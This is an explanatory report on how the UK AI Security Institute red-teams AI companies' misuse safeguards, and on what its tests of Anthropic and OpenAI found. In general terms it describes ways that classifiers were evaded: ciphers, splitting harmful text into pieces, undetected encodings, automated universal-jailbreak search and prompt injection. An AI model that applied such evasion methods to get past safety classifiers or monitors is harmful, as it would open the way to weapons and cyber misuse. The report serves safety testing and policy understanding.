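# How the UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards against AI misuse

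## What are misuse safeguards, and how does the UK AI Security Institute test them?

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add safeguards because a model that can help a biologist plan an experiment, or a programmer find a security flaw, can give the same help to someone who wants to hurt people. The main worries are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which one person could use to harm many people. The companies test their own safeguards, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, also tests them, mostly by red-teaming, which means posing as an attacker and trying to get past the safeguards.

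### A government tester without legal powers

The UK government launched the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the present name on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched the institute's concern with security: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

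AISI tests models by voluntary agreement. It is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The law seems unlikely to change soon. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone.

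AISI's Red Team, originally called the Safeguards team, is responsible for the institute's work on safeguards. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist, leads it. The Red Team now also researches whether models misbehave on their own, so a subteam focuses on misuse by people. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, AISI named Eric Winsor and Davies as the subteam's leaders and listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that receive its findings.

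AISI has a separate arrangement with each company. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, intended to inform governments about the risks and help the developers strengthen their systems. Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models with AISI since November 2023, according to Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025). In December 2025 the company and the government added a written agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It runs for 36 months, is not legally binding, and provides for AISI to have "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. Isaac and Larter list three research topics under the new partnership: monitoring models' reasoning, social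 and emotional effects, and economic effects. None of these is about jailbreaks, so the agreement helps safeguard testing mainly by giving AISI access to the models.

In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, according to the company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It signed a parallel agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart and testing partner.

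### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to produce a dangerous pathogen. In a lightly defended system, the request goes straight to the model, and the only protection is trained refusal. The developer has trained the model on many harmful requests, rewarding it for declining, until it usually declines them. Because the model learned to refuse from examples, it may not refuse a request that looks unlike them. The developer has also trained it to be helpful, which makes it more likely to answer a request that resembles ordinary scientific work.

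A better defended system places a classifier in front of the model. A classifier is a separate model that reads text and flags or blocks harmful content. An input classifier reads the user's request, scores it, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. This helps because an attacker has to get past two models that learned different tasks. But the input classifier reads only the user's side of the conversation, so it can miss a disguised request or a question that is harmless by itself but dangerous as part of a larger plan. The company could lower the threshold to catch more of these, but that would also block students, doctors and vaccine researchers who ask about the same organisms.

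If the request gets through, an output classifier reads the model's answer as it is written and can cut it off. Harm is harder to hide at this point because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form. But the classifier may miss that information if it appears in a form its training did not cover, and it may pass an answer that contains only one harmless-looking part of it.

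Account bans work on a longer timescale. The company reviews a user's activity over many conversations and closes the account if the pattern suggests misuse. A person developing a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and a run of blocked requests is conspicuous even when no single one would justify a ban. However, the user may already have the answers when the ban arrives, and may return under another name. Measurement of this layer still seems to be at an early stage. AISI's 2026 job advertisement listed building a benchmark for monitoring misuse across multiple interactions as a possible project for a new recruit.

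Classifiers and bans protect a model only while the company runs it on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without these safeguards, and alter it to remove the refusals.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a system give an answer that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, and a screenshot on social media of a chatbot being offensive may show only a jailbreak of this kind. AISI's red team looks for stronger ones, called universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Davies (2025), in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, described a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting information that is both harmful and accurate. A universal jailbreak against one company's system may not work on another's, and it may cover only one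 field of harm, such as biology.

Universal jailbreaks matter more than one-off jailbreaks because serious harm takes many steps. A person with little training who set out to make a biological weapon would have many questions, some of which would come up only after something had gone wrong. Suppose the project needs 100 answers, and a skilled attacker needs five hours to get each one past the safeguards. One-off jailbreaks would take 500 hours in total, and every failed attempt would give the company another chance to notice the account and close it. If a universal jailbreak also took five hours to find, the attacker would spend those hours once and could then ask whatever the project required, including questions nobody foresaw. The attacker could also give the jailbreak to someone with no jailbreaking skill. AISI's main public measure of robustness is therefore the number of hours a skilled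 red-teamer needs to find a working universal jailbreak.

The argument is weaker for harms that need only one answer from the model, because a jailbreak that works for only one question is then as bad as a universal one. Most biological, chemical and complex cyber attacks need more than one answer, which is a large part of why the red team concentrates on them.

### A test from start to finish

A test needs a line between what the system should answer and what it should block. The company sets this line in its policy, and testers check it with a list of specific requests that the safeguards should stop. Davies explained that companies have put dedicated effort into blocking a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and that other harmful requests are much easier to get through. A list that mixed the two would make the result harder to interpret. For the tests in AISI (2024), published that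 May, staff used a public set of harmful questions and also wrote a private set, limited to information that people with benign purposes are unlikely to need, so a harmful answer to a private question cannot be defended as a service to legitimate users.

AISI usually has little time to test a model because the company wants to release it. AISI therefore prepares its tests before the model arrives, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and the structure of the final report, and senior researchers review them. Staff choose the exact prompts later because those depend on the model.

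AISI asks the company for access to the version of the model that the public will use and to a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's engineers about the defences. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supplied tools and safeguard details that are not public. This access, which ordinary attackers lack, lets a few people working for a few weeks test the defences one at a time and see which fail. But AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies build and train their top models, according to The New York Times.

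To protect companies' secrets, AISI gives every main company and every pre-release test a code name and restricts the details to a named list of staff. It also wants guarantees that companies will not log the test questions, since a developer who had seen them could prepare for them, which would make the next result less informative.

How long AISI spends on testing depends on what it finds. In 2024, it described a scheme, which it called a work in progress, that starts with quick automated tests. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are concerning, staff spend another week or two on manual work, which can include devising new attacks. The most serious cases get several weeks of full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system.

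The institute's testers search for jailbreaks both by hand and with automated tools. The New York Times described four of its experts trying to get an unnamed chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but it gave full instructions after they used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts. One such success does not show that a jailbreak is universal. An attack that works only on the questions used to develop it is of little use to someone with a long project. In its 2024 tests, AISI checked for generality by developing each attack on a small set of questions and then measuring how well it worked on questions it had held back.

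Testers score two things: compliance, which is whether the system answers the harmful request or refuses, and correctness, which is whether the answer is right. They measure correctness separately because a jailbreak can get a model to comply but make its answers worse. They then compare the results with those of the helpful-only model. Suppose that model answers 80 of 100 forbidden questions well. If the jailbroken public system answers 75 well, the safeguards are blocking almost none of the harmful help the model can give. If it complies with all 100 but answers only 10 well, the jailbreak gives an attacker little useful help. In 2024, instead of making this comparison, AISI asked the same models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and checked whether accuracy dropped.

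Much of the grading is automated, and human experts check a share of it. Automated grading is least reliable on partly correct answers. In the chemistry and biology part of the 2024 exercise, AISI's grading model accepted a wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time, but it often disagreed with the experts about what counted as partly correct. Agreement between the grader and humans was 0.52 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves. AISI said it had since improved the grader. Partly correct answers matter in a safeguard test because they may still be enough for someone who can fill in the rest.

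AISI reports its results privately to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told The New York Times. The company might add refusal training, retrain a classifier on the new attack, or change how the layers of safeguards fit together. A retest then has to check that neither the original jailbreak nor a modest variation on it still works, since a company can block one exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The company is not obliged to make the fix or allow the retest. AISI also keeps much of its research from the public, so outsiders often cannot tell which weaknesses it found or how many a company repaired.

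The institute's first published results, from May 2024, now serve mainly as a baseline. AISI evaluated five public models, which it identified only by colours, and reported jailbreak tests for four of them. Most of the four usually refused harmful questions when no attack was used, though one complied with up to 28 per cent of the private set. All four were highly vulnerable to basic attacks, complying in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when given five attempts at each question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The attacks did not substantially reduce accuracy on the harmless comparison questions, which suggested that the harmful answers could also be correct.

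## What did testing with Anthropic and OpenAI find and change?

Since AISI's 2024 tests, Anthropic and OpenAI have put classifiers around their most capable models, and AISI has tested several generations of both companies' defences. Its testers have kept finding universal jailbreaks. The companies have blocked most of the ones they disclosed, and Anthropic redesigned its system in response to one.

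### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules that divides content into allowed and forbidden classes. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude writes large numbers of made-up requests and answers for each class. Anthropic translates these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks to add variety, then uses them to train an input classifier and an output classifier. It also trains both on harmless questions from a contractor to keep them from blocking ordinary users. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

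Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. But the prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless questions, which probably made it harder to break.

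Anthropic then built a more practical version. Its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours, not much more than the bounty hunters had. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

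### What the government testers found

AISI had red-teamed early prototypes of the classifiers, and its work with Anthropic continued. By September 2025, both AISI and CAISI had tested several versions, including those guarding Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports the two agencies' findings together, so it is unclear which agency made which finding.

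Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then adapt it to stronger defences. The testers also had a list of specific prohibited requests, documents on the safeguards' design, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. The two sides were in touch daily at critical stages.

Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses with fairly limited changes. Early classifiers were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions cause a model to behave in ways its designers did not intend. Anthropic patched those flaws. The testers also got past the classifiers by disguising harmful text with ciphers and breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic improved its detection and filtering in response.

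One universal jailbreak led to a much larger change. It encoded harmful conversations in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, because similar encodings would still have worked if it had blocked only that one. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response when it published its account.

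### The 2026 successor

The first system's output classifier read the model's answer without the question, so a disguised answer could look innocent to it even when anyone who had seen the question would understand the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, do not trace this design to a particular finding by AISI or CAISI. But it addresses the same kinds of weakness that Anthropic had described in September, and they thank both agencies for red-teaming versions of the system, so the government testing probably influenced the design.

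The attacks that beat the older system often made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues were only partly reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggested that attackers could find versions that harmed the answers less.

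The exchange classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old pair, so Anthropic added a cheaper first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system cost roughly one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests.

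Anthropic paid red-teamers to try to get each design to answer eight forbidden questions. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack drew out answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
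| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. That is a good result, but the improvement over the oldest design could easily be luck, since at that design's rate the 198,000 attempts on the final version would have found only about four vulnerabilities. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate, which is better evidence that the exchange classifier helps. Even this comparison is rough, because the protected model, the questions and the payments varied.

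Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design in more than half a million attempts. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme, whom they do not name, did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. Both products were trained to refuse harmful requests and had two further checks. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower "monitor" model then reasoned about whether the content was too dangerous to show. OpenAI also banned the accounts of users who sought help with biological weapons.

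OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse, helpful-only models and prototypes of the safeguards, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI could read the monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it reaches a decision. OpenAI also switched off some defences for the tests, including account bans. The two teams met about once a week, and as results came in, OpenAI built special configurations for AISI to test.

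The early tests used an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, AISI found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.) OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for more testing.

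AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during the collaboration. OpenAI responded to some by training its classifiers further, and it used a collection of AISI's universal jailbreaks to test and improve its monitoring system. AISI also found product settings that let harmful content enter or leave the system without passing through moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these problems, which OpenAI fixed by changing the configuration.

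GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's trained refusals without making its answers worse. The monitoring models flagged the output of most of these jailbreaks, but one evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card on release day. OpenAI said that anyone developing this jailbreak on the public product would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

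OpenAI reported AISI's overall view that the collaboration had substantially strengthened the safeguards. By the end of the rapid testing, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags.

OpenAI's best-known fix from that summer came from CAISI's work. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI system while it is working for someone else. The attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These flaws endangered the product's users, whereas AISI was looking for ways that users could get dangerous help.

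### Cyber safeguards in 2026

By 2026 AISI was also testing OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours of expert red-teaming. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it to check had a configuration problem. OpenAI said the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside testers' campaigns.

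In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with what it described as its most robust safeguards yet. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, had a new kind of classifier that monitors a model's internal activity and can pause an answer for a second check. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and on none after further changes.

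According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

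### How much did privileged access matter?

AISI's testers had help that a real attacker would lack, so their successes may make the safeguards look weaker than they are. With GPT-5.6, for instance, they could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. An outsider whose attempt fails usually sees a refusal and has to guess which defence caught it. OpenAI argued that, without such help, malicious users would find it much harder to reach some of the failures AISI found in the 2025 tests.

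OpenAI's other tests offer some evidence that access helped AISI. For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained information that would be useful in practice for developing bioweapons, and that its monitor would have blocked those. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours and found one possible way past the monitoring system, but it made the answers much worse. Neither group reported a jailbreak as effective as AISI's, which evaded every layer of safeguards. AISI's access may explain the difference, but so may its skill and the months it had spent on OpenAI's systems.

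The testing of ChatGPT Agent also produced evidence that bans can work. OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement process, which queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. A real attacker would have more reason to be careful and might spread the work across several accounts.

Testers have a few weeks and a small staff, while attackers are numerous and can take as long as they like. The argument for privileged access is that it makes up for some of that difference. Access also matters mainly while someone is developing a jailbreak, because people with no inside knowledge can use a finished one. Outsiders sometimes develop jailbreaks too, as entrants without AISI's level of access did when they found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demonstration, although Anthropic had made their task easier by grading answers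 automatically and leaving the classifiers unchanged all week.

The hours AISI spent are therefore a poor estimate of how long an attack would take an outsider, who would probably need more time. But the weaknesses were real, and the companies had good reason to fix them regardless of how the testers found them.

### Do fixes make the next attack harder?

Blocking every jailbreak that testers report does not show how hard the next one is to find, so a company's safeguards may still be easy to break. OpenAI's experience strongly supports this concern. It had patched seven universal jailbreaks by July 2025, but in August AISI had another that passed every layer of safeguards around GPT-5. A year later, AISI was finding new ones in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. The fall from 10 per cent to zero in OpenAI's automated testing involved only one known attack, so it is weak evidence about unknown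 ones.

Some fixes do protect against more than the attack that prompted them. Anthropic's exchange classifier removed a general blind spot, and new attacks against the later designs succeeded less often. In 2025, AISI also judged that new attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards had become harder to develop by the end of testing. The 40-fold rise in expert time that AISI has measured is similar evidence.

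Most of the evidence of progress on cyber misuse comes from OpenAI itself. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also retests old jailbreaks to check that they remain blocked. Astra's refusal rates were also high in a separate set of tests covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts in those tests came from an automated attacker that had played no part in generating the training data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This partly answers the objection, but the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a human expert can study each refusal and try something else.

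Attackers' methods are improving as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If others develop similar tools, jailbreaks could become easier to find even as safeguards improve.

The most direct way to check a fix is to have skilled testers attack the updated system again and record how long they take. The configuration problem prevented AISI from doing this for GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

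## How hard are safeguards to break, and why does it vary?

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI's list of Red Team posts up to late November 2026 shows no exceptions since then, and its testers found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that year. AISI keeps many results private, so an unreported exception is possible.

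The effort needed still varies enormously. Some systems take an expert ten minutes and others most of a working day.

### The 40-fold comparison

AISI's best-known figure is a 40-fold difference in how long it took to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In both cases AISI was looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the later system, the expert had to develop a new attack, and the work took over seven hours.

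In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That wording suggests the two systems were successive models from one company, but AISI has not named them or said that the same company made them. AISI has also found a tenfold difference between companies' models of about the same age. If the two systems came from different companies, part of the 40-fold difference may be due to differences between the companies rather than progress over time.

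The seven hours also includes the time spent inventing a new attack, whereas the ten-minute break used a public attack that someone had already discovered. If the seven-hour jailbreak leaked, the next person might break the later system in minutes, until the company blocked the attack. The time experts need therefore depends on what attackers already know as well as on the safeguards.

The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on the attacker's skill. AISI's testers develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve, so seven hours of their time in 2025 may reflect a stronger defence than seven hours would have a year earlier. The seven hours are hard to compare with the six that AISI needed for GPT-5.5, both for this reason and because the GPT-5.5 test was of cyber safeguards. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

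AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but the comparison does not show how much longer. It also does not show how dangerous the answers were, because the testers measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could follow them. Biology is one of the most heavily defended fields, so a large gain there is weak evidence of gains against other kinds of misuse.

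The comparison is still good evidence that at least one company had built a much stronger defence. Someone who could only copy other people's attacks could probably have broken the earlier system, but not the later one.

### Companies, requests and access

For its other comparisons, AISI counted a jailbreak only if the answers were nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. Davies reports that, among the latest models at the end of 2025, one company's took about 30 minutes to break for biological misuse and another's took about five hours. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much a company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its products get the best defences. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

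The type of request makes an even larger difference. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies design some safeguards for a single kind of harm, so a classifier trained to recognise questions about biological weapons may not block a request for malware. Safeguards can have gaps even within one field. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

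Some harms are also harder to block without getting in the way of legitimate users. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where professionals break into systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic points out that an attacker and a professional may take exactly the same actions, and that the only difference is who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A model usually cannot check either of these. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block high-risk activities of this kind until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be legitimate.

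Open-weight models are the hardest to defend. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Classifiers and bans do not protect downloaded copies, refusals are easy to remove, and the company cannot fix weaknesses it later discovers in them. When AISI ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks in 2026, the model's occasional refusals barely slowed the testers.

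Once a model has been downloaded, only protections built into the model itself can still work. Developers can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models and left other abilities intact, but that further training could undo it. Companies can also weaken a closed model's defences by giving customers more control, such as by letting them train it on their own data.

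### Are more capable models safer?

When Davies entered the field, some people expected jailbreaks to fade as models became intelligent enough to recognise what an attacker was doing. AISI checked this idea using data from a public competition that it sponsored and helped to judge. Gray Swan (2025), the AI security company that ran the competition, gave 22 models anonymous names and simulated tools for tasks such as opening medical records or making purchases. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make these agents break their rules in 44 scenarios.

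The scenarios covered leaks of private data, harmful goals, prohibited information and forbidden actions. Participants could attack by talking to the agent or by planting instructions in something it would read, such as a log file. Automated judges scored the attempts, and AISI's experts decided appeals.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI models misbehave. Only about 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) succeeded, but participants broke every model repeatedly and produced every type of bad behaviour they targeted. Success rates ranged from 1.47 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, to 6.49 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

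The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. AISI compared the attacks' average success rate against each model with that model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and got an R² of 0.097.

More capable models tended to be slightly harder to break. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability, measured by GPQA score, account for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, for example, have comparable capabilities but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded.

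A second competition gave almost the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 newer models. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31 (R² of about 0.096). With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30 per cent of the time.

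Capability may matter more among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. But Anthropic may also have put more work into defending its best model.

Both competitions are indirect evidence about misuse. In the second, every attack came from an outsider rather than the user. AISI's own tests are more direct evidence, and in those AISI has also seen no strong evidence that more capable models are harder to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, because it may understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

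Davies instead credits deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against jailbreaks. OpenAI attributes its recent gains to new classifiers, automated red-teaming and new training techniques. Companies have an interest in saying their spending worked, but it is hard to see what else would make one model 30 times harder to break for biology than for other harms.

### Robustness in dollars

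FAR.AI, one of the outside groups that tested GPT-5, has since compared companies by the cost of an attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of which they adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They tested the attacks in June and July 2026 with harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one field.

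| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figures are statistical lower bounds. The testers found no universal jailbreak in those two models, so they could only estimate the minimum an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend.

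These results largely agree with AISI's. The gap between companies is even wider, at more than a hundredfold, and the two strongest models come from companies that have been improving layered defences for over a year. Companies again seem to give biology special attention. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. But the newer model did no better in the other four fields, which is a small piece of evidence that newer models aren't automatically safer.

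The two groups seem to disagree about the strongest systems, because AISI has broken every one it tested, while FAR.AI failed to break two of its four. Most of this difference comes from their methods. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, while AISI's experts adapt theirs to the model's responses. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, but AISI broke both that model and GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's method is therefore good at identifying weak systems but cannot show how strong the others are. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

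A model can also pass this test and still have narrower weaknesses. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber requests led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 just days after its launch.

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leave out the cost of building it, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. AISI's ten-minute figure similarly left out the time needed to discover the public attack. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were relevant and detailed, but not that they were correct, and they did not measure uplift. They doubt that accounting for accuracy would change the ranking, partly because recent research suggests that jailbreaks degrade answers less in more capable models. Their automated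 grader also missed about 24 per cent of the successful answers that human reviewers identified, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

### Do breakable safeguards buy time?

AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse even if experts can break every system. At first, only a few companies have models with the most dangerous abilities. The cost of building a model with those abilities falls quickly, so eventually many developers can build one, and some of them will not protect it. If the first companies defend their models well, many would-be attackers have to wait for an unprotected model with the same abilities. In the meantime, software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare. This period is sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or expect a capability and when attackers can use it in practice.

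Safeguards can be useful even if they can be broken. A safeguard that takes seven hours to jailbreak might delay a skilled attacker by a day but keep an unskilled one out for months. This works only if finished jailbreaks do not circulate widely, or if companies quickly block those that do.

For cyberattacks, open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested the models on 70 separate cyber tasks and on simulated networks, where they had to carry out long attacks by themselves. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one simulated network, where the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which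 was almost seven months older.

In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research separately estimated open models to be about 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks, which is within AISI's range.

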